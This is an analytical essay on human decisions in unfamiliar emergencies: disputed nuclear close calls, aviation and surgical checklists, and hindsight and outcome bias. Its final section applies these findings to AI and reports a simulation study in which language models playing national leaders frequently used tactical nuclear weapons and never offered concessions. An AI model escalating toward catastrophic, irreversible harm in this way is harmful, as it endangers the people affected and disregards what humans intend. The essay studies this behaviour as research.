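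Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, according to Time. The cross-checks had worked each time, but a few successes can't show that failure was impossible. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the American nuclear forces, argues that extra safeguards can also make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. The training tape, which was meant to prepare people for an attack, is a good example.

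Some American weapons also had far weaker checks. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to escort home an American spy plane that had strayed over the Soviet Union. Lewis and colleagues quote Sagan's conclusion that the decision to use them was effectively up to the pilot.

### What happened aboard B-59

That same day, American ships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signals, but the submarine's crew did not know. Its batteries were exhausted, and it surfaced that night among American ships and aircraft.

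In the usual story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, stopped him, but the accounts it is based on disagree on important points. The National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident alongside other recollections.

| Witness | Where he was | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
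| Arkhipov, 1997 | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Aircraft fired past the submarine and lights blinded the captain, who could have ordered a dive. Arkhipov mentions neither a nuclear order nor his own role |
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio interception, from 1995 | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, and others calmed him |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo |
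| Ryurik Ketov, 2012 | Commanding another submarine | Savitsky gave both orders, but a signalling officer blocked his way down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back |

The witnesses disagree about whether the submarine was submerged or on the surface during the crisis. Lewis and colleagues, drawing on Orlov, describe Savitsky under water as the charges exploded, wondering whether war had already begun. They write that Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for instructions from Moscow. In Ketov's version, the submarine was on the surface and Savitsky's order never reached the torpedo officer. Arkhipov's account also describes events on the surface. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, some of the other submarine commanders reportedly doubted that Savitsky would have given such an order.

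It is also unclear how close the submarine came to firing. Lewis and colleagues report that a launch needed the agreement of three senior officers, so people often describe Arkhipov as casting the deciding vote. Ketov's account includes no vote. Lewis and colleagues also write that each submarine had three nuclear torpedoes, but a September 1962 Soviet planning report published by the Archive lists one per submarine.

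American deck logs confirm the practice charges and the surfacing, but could not record what the submarine's officers said to one another. Arkhipov's silence about a nuclear order is weak evidence that there was none, because he had reason to leave things out. He objected to the publication of Orlov's story and saw it as an attack on the Soviet armed forces. Several crew members reported an order, so one was probably given, though they may have influenced one another over the decades.

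The lesson of Arkhipov's restraint depends on which account is correct. If he was on the tower and recognised the signals, he simply had better information than the captain, who had been blinded by searchlights. If he argued for waiting while the submarine was submerged, he did so without knowing whether war had begun, which would be much better evidence of reluctance to take an irreversible step.

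### Perroots and Able Archer

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces.

The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that the Soviet alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It found that the officers involved had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them how Soviet thinking might have changed. Perroots may have stayed calm partly because he did not know how frightened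 Soviet leaders might be. With better intelligence, he might have been more careful not to provoke them, or more inclined to prepare for an attack.

How much the Soviet Union feared an attack in 1983 remains disputed. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). But Lewis and colleagues quote General Andrian Danilevich of the Soviet General Staff as saying that nobody there believed an attack was imminent.

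### The contested Okinawa story

John Bordne, a former US Air Force missileman, said that crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received a coded order to launch 32 nuclear cruise missiles early on 28 October 1962. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) presents his account. In it, the senior field officer, Captain Bassett, questioned the order and telephoned the major who had sent it. The major then told the crews to stand down. Bordne heard only one side of the call.

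A second veteran anonymously supported Bordne's story, according to the Asia-Pacific Journal's *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, but other veterans of the missile force publicly rejected it in December 2015. Bordne said that the Air Force had cleared his memoir for publication, but that does not confirm that the event happened. There is no record of the order and no named witness to support him, so the story is too uncertain to use as evidence of how officers decide.

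### Calculation, mismatch or caution

None of the testimony describes an officer multiplying probabilities. Petrov came closest to weighing consequences when he considered what an attack would mean for the Americans, but he did this to judge whether they would attack, not to compare his own options. His emphasis on five missiles fits better with noticing that the warning didn't look like a real attack. The fire captain similarly noticed that a room was too hot and too quiet for the fire he expected. Unlike the captain, Petrov also knew enough about the source of his information, the satellites, to suspect a fault.

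Dislike of irreversible action could also have led Petrov to make the same report. If an alarm had shown hundreds of missiles and a clear trail, an officer who relied on the mismatch would probably have confirmed it, while one who mainly feared starting a war might still have hesitated. Petrov never faced such an alarm, which could have helped distinguish the two explanations. He told the BBC that nobody could have corrected any mistake he made, so he clearly felt the stakes, but that could have pushed him either way, since dismissing a real attack would also have been a mistake.

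Researchers could put early-warning officers through simulated alarms and separately vary the number of missiles reported, the system's record of failure and whether anyone could reverse the next step. The officers would know that no missiles were coming, but their choices would at least show which changes made them doubt the alarm. Interviews alone can't show this, especially since researchers can only interview people about alarms that didn't end in disaster.

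## Checklists and written aids for rare emergencies

An officer who doubts an alarm, as Petrov did, has to rely on his own judgement under pressure. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants try to depend less on such judgement by writing down in advance what people should do. A checklist gives a crew instructions that someone worked out in calm conditions, so it helps most when that person anticipated a similar emergency.

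### What a checklist does and what it needs

Stress reduces how much people can hold in mind, but Burian and colleagues point out that it affects well-practised movements much less. A pilot may therefore fly competently and still forget something obvious. One crew with a pressurisation problem at night had trouble reading their checklist, and later reported that they should have turned on the cockpit lights sooner.

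A checklist lets people read the steps instead of remembering them. It also puts the steps in order, which matters when one depends on another, and shows everyone present what will happen next.

To get these benefits, people have to choose the right checklist and have time to use it. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes it took to descend and land, an average of 46 seconds each. They worked largely from memory, and one recalled having time to consult the written versions only twice.

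Whoever writes a procedure also has to have foreseen the situation in which it is used. Another pilot reported that the memorised response to cockpit smoke included switching off two fans. That was sensible in flight, but on the ground one of those fans was the main source of cooling for the aircraft's equipment, which then overheated.

### Trials in simulated operating rooms

The best evidence that checklists help comes from surgery. In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues reported a trial in which 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6 per cent of critical steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary from a US health agency, adds that every team did better with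 checklists, and that 97 per cent of participants would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

Because each team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. But the trial measured whether teams carried out recommended steps, not whether patients survived, and a list of recommended steps is bound to improve that measure. The crises were also rare only for individual clinicians. They occur fairly often in a large hospital, and clinicians as a group know how to treat them.

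*Evaluation of anesthesiology residents*, a smaller experiment from 2025, found a smaller benefit. It concerned malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs.

In *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*, 15 pairs of residents treated a simulated case with a poster, a phone application or no aid. Pairs without an aid earned 81 per cent of the available marks for technical skill, and the average for all pairs was 87 per cent. If the three groups were the same size, pairs with an aid averaged about 90 per cent. No pair left out an essential treatment, and the aids did not significantly change how stressed the residents felt. The aids therefore seem to have helped residents remember details rather than stay calm, though 15 pairs are too few to be sure.

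Newer research also examines how an aid should look. *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs* (van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier evidence that such aids cut missed critical steps by 75 per cent. It compares two layouts with identical content, which separates the effect of the layout from the effect of the advice.

A written aid may matter most when the right step is drastic. *Emergency Airway Management*, a review of aids for breathing emergencies, discusses patients whom doctors can neither intubate nor supply with oxygen in any other way. Anaesthetists and intensive care doctors meet this situation an average of 2.6 times in a career. They must cut an opening in the patient's neck, but even specialists trained to do this may hesitate or fail to recognise that it is necessary. A written instruction could prompt them to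 make the cut and give them permission to do it.

Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, note that aids may be available in an emergency and still go unused. They suspected that clinicians did not know how an aid could help, and surveyed one American anaesthesia department before and after it introduced new aids. Such a survey can show why clinicians think they did not use an aid, but not whether their patients did worse as a result.

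### Nuclear procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators could choose a procedure only after working out what had gone wrong. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was broken or unavailable. After 1979, procedures based on symptoms replaced the earlier ones. Operators use them to protect a few vital functions, such as cooling the core, whatever has caused the problem.

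One useful symptom is the gap between the temperature of the reactor's water and its boiling point, which depends on pressure. Suppose the water is at 290°C. At a pressure of 150 bar it would boil at about 342°C, so the margin is 52 degrees. If the pressure falls to 80 bar, the boiling point falls to about 295°C and the margin to 5 degrees. Operators might have a rule to keep the emergency pumps running whenever the margin is below 25 degrees. They would then do the same thing for a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or a leak that nobody had thought of.

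This works because faults can combine in a vast number of ways, but there are only a few ways to damage a reactor core. A procedure writer may therefore be able to list the outcomes to prevent without being able to list their causes.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concluded that the approach could work in theory, but raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms. For example, pressure falls when water leaks out of a reactor, but also when something cools the water too quickly and it shrinks. Pumping in cold water is vital if there is a leak, but can put dangerous stress on an overcooled reactor vessel. Operators also need working gauges to see symptoms, and those at Fukushima Daiichi lost most of theirs.

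### Swissair 111 and the order of the steps

On 2 September 1998 the pilots of Swissair Flight 111, flying from New York to Geneva, noticed an odd smell in the cockpit and then some smoke. TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the official Canadian report, records that they blamed the air conditioning. Within five minutes they decided to divert to Halifax. They did not know a fire was spreading above the ceiling. About 13 minutes after they noticed the smell, the autopilot disconnected and other systems began to fail. Seven minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

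Swissair had two checklists for tracing smoke, one for air conditioning smoke and one for smoke of unknown origin, although the manufacturer had merged them in its crew manual in 1993. TSB's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that Swissair kept both because the checklist for smoke of unknown origin cut power to many systems and made the aircraft harder to fly. Crews were to use the air conditioning checklist only if they were completely certain of the source. The investigators concluded that people cannot reliably tell one kind of smoke from another by sight and smell, so pilots could not be relied on to choose the right checklist.

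The general checklist typically took 20 to 30 minutes, and its last item was about landing. A crew that started it at the first smell and worked steadily would have reached that item at about the time Flight 111 crashed, or later.

That was a serious flaw in the checklist, but it probably did not cause these passengers' deaths. The pilots turned towards an airport without a checklist instruction to do so, and there is no sign that they began a checklist straight away. The fire was probably already self-sustaining when smoke reached the cockpit. The investigation also found that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had headed there at the first smell (findings republished by the American regulator, FAA 2022).

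The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB, 2000) recommended that crews prepare to land promptly whenever they find smoke from an unknown source. Canada's regulator later required flight manuals to tell pilots to do this while fighting the fire. Like the new nuclear procedures, the instruction lets people act before they know the cause.

Diverting for every cargo-smoke alarm leads to more needless diversions. Burian and colleagues cite 200 false alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. At that rate, diverting every time is worthwhile only if flying on with a real fire is more than 200 times as bad as a needless diversion. With a few hundred people on board, it very likely is. However, crews who have had many false alarms may stop believing them.

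### US Airways 1549 and a checklist for the wrong altitude

On 15 January 2009, geese flew into both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after it left New York's LaGuardia airport. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. It came down on the Hudson River 3 minutes and 32 seconds after the collision, and everyone survived.

Seventeen seconds after hitting a flock of birds, Captain Chesley Sullenberger called for the dual-engine failure checklist. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the American accident report, found that Airbus had designed the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where such failures seemed most likely. At the checklist's average descent rate of 1,600 feet a minute, a crew gliding from 20,000 feet would have about twelve and a half minutes.

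The checklist was three pages long. Airbus had added the instructions for landing on water in 2005 because crews had found it hard to jump between procedures. First Officer Jeffrey Skiles completed about a third of the checklist and never reached those instructions. He spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, with no way of knowing that they were too badly damaged to recover.

Sullenberger immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, although in the checklist this step came after the first attempts to restart the engines. This secured the electrical supply and kept the computer protection against stalling active. The NTSB concluded that the crew would not have reached this step if they had followed the checklist in order.

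He also compared places to land, without calculating expected values. He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice" because it would have left him no alternative if he fell short. The river was long, wide and smooth enough to land on. His reasoning resembles satisficing, with particular weight on avoiding a mistake he could not undo.

The captain needed written guidance as well as his own judgement. He believed he had kept a safe speed, but over the last 200 feet the aircraft flew 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed, which contributed to a hard impact and damage to the fuselage. The crew never reached the part of the checklist that contained advice on speed. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

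### Qantas 32 and too many checklists

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had far more time and instructions. An engine on their Airbus A380 failed a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and fragments of it cut through the wing. The aircraft's computer displayed a procedure for each fault it detected.

Burian and colleagues had expected electronic checklists to spare crews the search for the right page, and on this flight the computer displayed the relevant procedure dozens of times. But each procedure dealt with a single fault, and none accounted for the hole in the wing. When the computer displayed instructions to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, the pilots declined because they did not trust the damaged fuel system.

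Captain Richard de Crespigny later said that he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked. He imagined building a simple light aircraft from the remaining parts. This reduced the problem to whether the aircraft had enough lift, control, fuel and braking to land. The crew tested how the aircraft handled before the approach, and landed safely about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed.

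Like symptom-based procedures, his question starts from the functions that people must preserve. But the account is his own, and he gave it after a success. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, so some could work through the messages while others flew and checked the plan. The crew still spent much of the flight on the checklists.

### Compliance and judgement

Burian and colleagues write that aviation has not settled whether airlines should expect crews to complete every relevant checklist or to decide which ones the situation calls for. Stress makes people forget steps and misjudge what matters, which is a reason to have crews complete them all. But a checklist may not apply to the situation, and the crew has to recognise when it doesn't.

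Some invented figures show why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose that a checklist fits 80 per cent of emergencies, and that crews succeed at these rates:

| | Checklist fits | Checklist does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Crew follows it | 94% | 40% |
| Crew uses its own judgement | 77% | 60% |

Crews who always follow the checklist succeed 83.2 per cent of the time, and crews who always use their own judgement succeed 73.6 per cent of the time. Crews who can always tell whether the checklist fits do best, at 87.2 per cent. But crews who are wrong about the fit a quarter of the time succeed 82.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than crews who always comply. Letting people use their judgement therefore helps only if they can recognise a poor fit fairly reliably, which the doctors and operators who fixated on a wrong explanation failed to do.

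The case for following a checklist is strongest when the emergency is of a known kind and only its timing is unexpected, as in most of the surgical crises. The checklist then fits the problem, and the main danger is forgetting a step. When faults combine in an unfamiliar way, each checklist may still contain useful steps, but someone has to decide which to do first and whether any of them will make another fault worse. That takes time or spare people, and Qantas 32 had both. When time is very short, as on Flight 1549, people may only have time to pick out the few steps that matter most.

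Designers can build some of this judgement into the checklist. A NASA specialist told the NTSB's hearing that crews can become stuck in a procedure that no longer fits their situation, and suggested adding "gates", such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. That gate would have taken Skiles past the restart attempts to the advice on landing in water, but only if the checklist's writer had thought of losing both engines that low. Airbus had not considered writing a checklist for that.

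## How hindsight, outcomes and missing cases distort the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once you know how it turned out. After Flight 1549, for example, it seems obvious that Airbus should have written a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, but this was probably much less obvious before the accident. The bias is a serious problem for research on unprecedented emergencies because investigators, researchers and survivors usually know the outcome before they try to explain the decisions.

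### Knowing how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and the students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 students read only the description. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but for three of these groups the sentence was false.

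| Outcome | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The effect was larger here than for most of the other events. Across events and groups of students, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

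Some increase in the estimated probability can be reasonable, because an outcome is also evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each one back. The first four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth is blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball would be blue was 50 per cent before the fifth draw and 57 per cent after it. It would be a mistake to think that 57 per cent was also the right estimate before the fifth draw.

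Fischhoff's second experiment tested for that mistake. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An accident investigator faces much the same task when judging what a crew should have foreseen.

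The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Anyone who lists the clues at Three Mile Island likewise picks a few from more than a hundred alarms, already knowing which ones mattered.

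Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second one with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But FORRT, a project that tracks such attempts, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Researchers have found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, so the case for it does not depend on these few studies. According to Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might work.

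### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result reveals nothing new about the choice. Suppose a fire commander sends a team up the stairs with a 70% chance of success, and the team dies. Hindsight bias would lead a reviewer to think the chance was obviously lower. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 70% figure but still think worse of the commander than if the team had lived.

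In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions or gambles. In one case, a doctor chose an operation to relieve a man's heart condition, although it killed 8 per cent of patients. The man survived in one version and died in another. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so learning the outcome gave them no further evidence about the choice. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good.

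The first of these studies had only 20 participants, and each judged both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people, each judging either good or bad outcomes, so that participants could not simply react to the contrast. They found a bias in the same direction.

Experts judging their own field do the same. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary, and each reviewer saw only one of the two. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 when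 a permanent injury was made temporary. The difference between versions was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

These reviewers had a partial excuse because, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, they may have suspected that a permanent injury meant the doctor had been slower or rougher than the file showed. If half of all decisions are good, and good decisions fail 20 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent, only 29 per cent of failures follow a good decision. An outcome is therefore useful evidence when little else is known, but it should count for much less when a flight recorder or a full set of notes shows what the person knew and did.

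PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which experienced pilots also judged decisions by their results.

### Flying Flight 1549 again

Hindsight can distort tests as well as opinions, as the investigation of the Hudson River landing shows. In April 2009 the NTSB had pilots fly the accident in simulators in Toulouse to find out whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. The pilots knew what would happen and turned towards a runway as soon as the engines lost thrust. Investigators discarded five runs with faulty data, and eight of the remaining 15 ended in a successful landing. Pilots succeeded in five of seven attempts on one LaGuardia runway, two of six on another and one of two at Teterboro, in New Jersey.

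But Captain Sullenberger first had to realise that both engines had failed and then decide what to do. When the investigators tried again with a 35-second delay to allow for this, the aircraft did not reach the runway.

They recorded only one such run. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the inquiry's hearing, wrote in BCA's *The real story behind the miracle on the Hudson* that none of the pilots reached an airport once the delay was added, which gives the impression of several runs. A single run is weak evidence, but the record of the real flight supports the result. About a minute after hitting the geese, the aircraft was already down to about 1,650 feet and had no thrust to climb again.

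Sumwalt writes that the board worried the successful simulator runs would make Sullenberger look wrong. CBS News reported that an immediate turn would have "barely" got the aircraft back, but that he could not have known this. Even pilots who knew what was coming reached a runway only about half the time, and a failed attempt could have ended in a crowded part of the city. Judged by those risks, the river was a good choice regardless of the outcome.

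But the good outcome probably makes Sullenberger's decision to land on the Hudson look safer than it was. Pilots also tried water landings in the simulator, aiming to descend at half a degree, the angle Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft for ditching. In 11 of 12 usable runs they came down more steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Sullenberger's angle was 3.4 degrees. The first ferry reached the aircraft within about four minutes. If the fuselage had broken up, or the ferries had been further away, people might now cite the eight simulator runs in which pilots reached a runway as proof that he chose badly.

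### Successes that nobody writes up

Some emergencies never enter the record. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the visible cases without allowing for the missing ones. If 100 commanders improvise and 100 follow procedure, but successful improvisations are much more likely than the other cases to become articles or training stories, the record will make improvisation look more effective than it was.

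| | Improvised | Followed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 60 |
| Successes written up | 36 (90%) | 6 (10%) |
| Failed | 60 | 40 |
| Failures investigated, if half are | 30 | 20 |
| Apparent success rate, counting written-up successes and investigated failures | 36 of 66 (55%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |

Someone who reads only about successes in this example will find six improvisers for every commander who followed procedure, although following procedure worked more often. Even if they also read the accident reports, they will miss 54 of the 60 procedural successes. If researchers knew the reporting rates, they could recover the true numbers by dividing the 36 reported successes from improvising by 0.9 and the 6 from following procedure by 0.1. Nobody knows these rates for real emergencies.

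The figures are invented, but the direction seems plausible for aviation and firefighting. A crew that handles an engine failure by the book gets little attention beyond a routine report, whereas Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson became the subject of a film. Failures can also draw more attention than successes. The meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi drew far more than the successful shutdown at Fukushima Daini.

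Jerker Denrell studied the same problem in business. Companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, and managers who fail lose their jobs, so evidence about what they did becomes scarce (Stanford GSB, 2004). This makes risky methods look better than they are. Suppose every cautious company earns 5, while half of the risky ones earn 15 and half lose 5. Both groups average 5. If the companies that lose money close, the remaining risky companies all earn 15, and the cautious strategy looks worse. An ambitious manager may then copy the risky one. A fire service could make the same error by promoting commanders whose gambles paid off and having them teach new commanders.

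### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn the wrong lesson even from a case they know well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

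One escape is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a commander thinks a type of roof has either a 1 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of collapsing, and considers the two equally likely, so the average estimate is 3 per cent. If one roof holds, that estimate should fall only to 2.96 per cent. If the roof sagged badly before the crew got out, the estimate should probably rise.

How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they prepare for the next hazard. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes between seeing it as a disaster that was avoided and as one that almost happened. People who see a disaster avoided take fewer precautions against the next hazard, while reminders of the harm it could have caused make them more careful. The reactor manufacturer's failure to warn other plants after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse fits this pattern, although delays inside the company could explain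 it without any misjudgement of the risk.

### What experts remember

Interviews with experts are vulnerable to these distortions because the expert also knows how the event turned out. In early 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, researchers asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Fischhoff reports that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A commander may similarly remember expecting a floor to collapse when he had barely considered it.

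People may also be unaware of what influenced them. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. They had apparently come up with explanations that sounded sensible, without intending to lie.

Experts also have reputations to protect. Fischhoff notes that it is flattering to believe, or to let others believe, that we knew all along. Motives other than vanity can shape an account too. Yoshida expected others to judge his decisions at Fukushima, and Arkhipov had reasons to protect his navy. Even an honest witness can be wrong, as Sullenberger was about his airspeed. The flight recorder could be used to correct that error, but not his memory of what he was thinking.

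Interviewers using the critical decision method reduce these problems by asking about specific details. "What could you see at that moment?" is easier to answer accurately than "Why did you do that?", and going through the timeline more than once can expose contradictions. Interviewers can also compare the answers with radio logs, instrument data or video. These steps cannot reveal an option that a commander considered briefly and then forgot.

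In the fireground study, officers matched a familiar pattern at 127 of 156 decision points and compared options at 18. Pattern matching would lose its majority only if at least 49 of those 127 were actually comparisons that the officers had forgotten. They would then have forgotten 49 of 67 comparisons, or nearly three-quarters. That seems unlikely because interviewers asked about alternatives directly, so the main finding is fairly safe, although the exact percentage is less reliable.

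### Experiments and stories

The evidence on unfamiliar emergencies varies a great deal in how well it withstands these biases.

| Finding | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists reduce missed steps in surgical crises | Randomised trial in simulated operating rooms | Known emergencies, no real patients |
| Surprise disrupts a practised stall recovery | Experiment on the same pilots, surprised and not surprised | A distraction may explain part of the effect |
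| Varied practice helps pilots with a new combination of faults | Experiment with mostly random assignment | Only 20 pilots, tested soon afterwards |
| A familiar solution can hide a better one | Experiments on chess players | No danger |
| Pilots enter storms more often near the airport | Radar tracks, including flights that landed safely | No random assignment |
| Experienced commanders seldom compare options | Interviews, with some support from video | Memory and the choice of incidents |
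| People can devise a new response in mortal danger | Case histories such as Mann Gulch | Known outcomes, few survivors |
| Officers doubted false nuclear alarms | Testimony and some official records | Few cases, none followed by nuclear war |

A case history such as Dodge's can show that something is possible, even if many other cases are missing, but not how often people try it and fail. A foreman who died beside an escape fire that didn't work might have left no evidence that he had tried one.

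Investigators could remove some of the bias by having one group collect the facts and another judge the decisions. The judges would receive the cockpit recording and instrument data only up to the moment of the decision, mixed with records from flights that ended well. They would write down what they expected to happen and what they would do, and only then learn the outcome.

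## What the human evidence suggests about trained AI systems

Researchers can repeat an emergency with a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text and then from rewards for good answers. They can restart the model, change one fact and run the emergency again, whereas a fire commander would remember the first time. Repeating the emergency this way avoids some of the problems with the human record, such as faulty memories and successes that nobody wrote up.

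In a dangerous situation unlike those in its training, a model might weigh the consequences of its options, apply a pattern it has learned or fail erratically. The earlier example of the burning building suggests how to tell these apart. The commander had learned to withdraw at a 2 per cent risk of collapse, and should have withdrawn sooner when a collapse became ten times as costly. A model in the commander's place might respond in these ways:

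| How the model decides | A collapse becomes ten times as costly | The wording changes but the facts do not | The same question comes up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences | Withdraws at a lower risk | Same choice | Same choice |
| Applies a learned pattern | Withdraws at the old risk | May choose differently | Same choice |
| Fails erratically | No steady change | No steady change | Choices vary |

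A real model may mix all three, and one that weighs consequences can still get them wrong.

### The argument from people to models

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that humans are the best evidence about how learning systems come to behave as they do. They apply this argument mainly to values. For example, simple inborn rewards and experience lead most parents to care about their children, although nobody is born knowing whom they will love. The same reasoning could apply to emergencies, because a commander and a model have both learned from past cases and then face one that does not fit.

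Critics object that evolution shaped human reactions but nothing similar has shaped models. The usual reply is that a comparison can be useful without a shared origin, as when aircraft designers learned from birds. The comparison depends on whether the same mechanism is at work in both people and models, which similar behaviour cannot establish. Similar behaviour is especially weak evidence here because models learn from human writing. A model that escalates in a crisis may be imitating the generals in its training text, without having anything that works like fear.

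The human findings are therefore best treated as hypotheses to check one at a time.

### Thinking ahead in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as Kennedy's advisers spoke in their recorded meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

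Much of this reasoning is about consequences. In one game, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would learn that sustained pressure worked. Claude then escalated sharply. But the game required a forecast before every action, so it can't show whether the models would have thought ahead if they hadn't been required to.

The models escalated often. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident built into the game made its chosen action more extreme.

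These choices would be appalling if a government made them, but they do not show that the models failed to weigh consequences. The game had a winner and nobody could die in it, so a model that calculated only its chance of winning might have made similar choices.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. A player who is about to lose anyway has little to lose by gambling, and this is a simpler explanation than a likeness to people, who also sometimes gamble under threat. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

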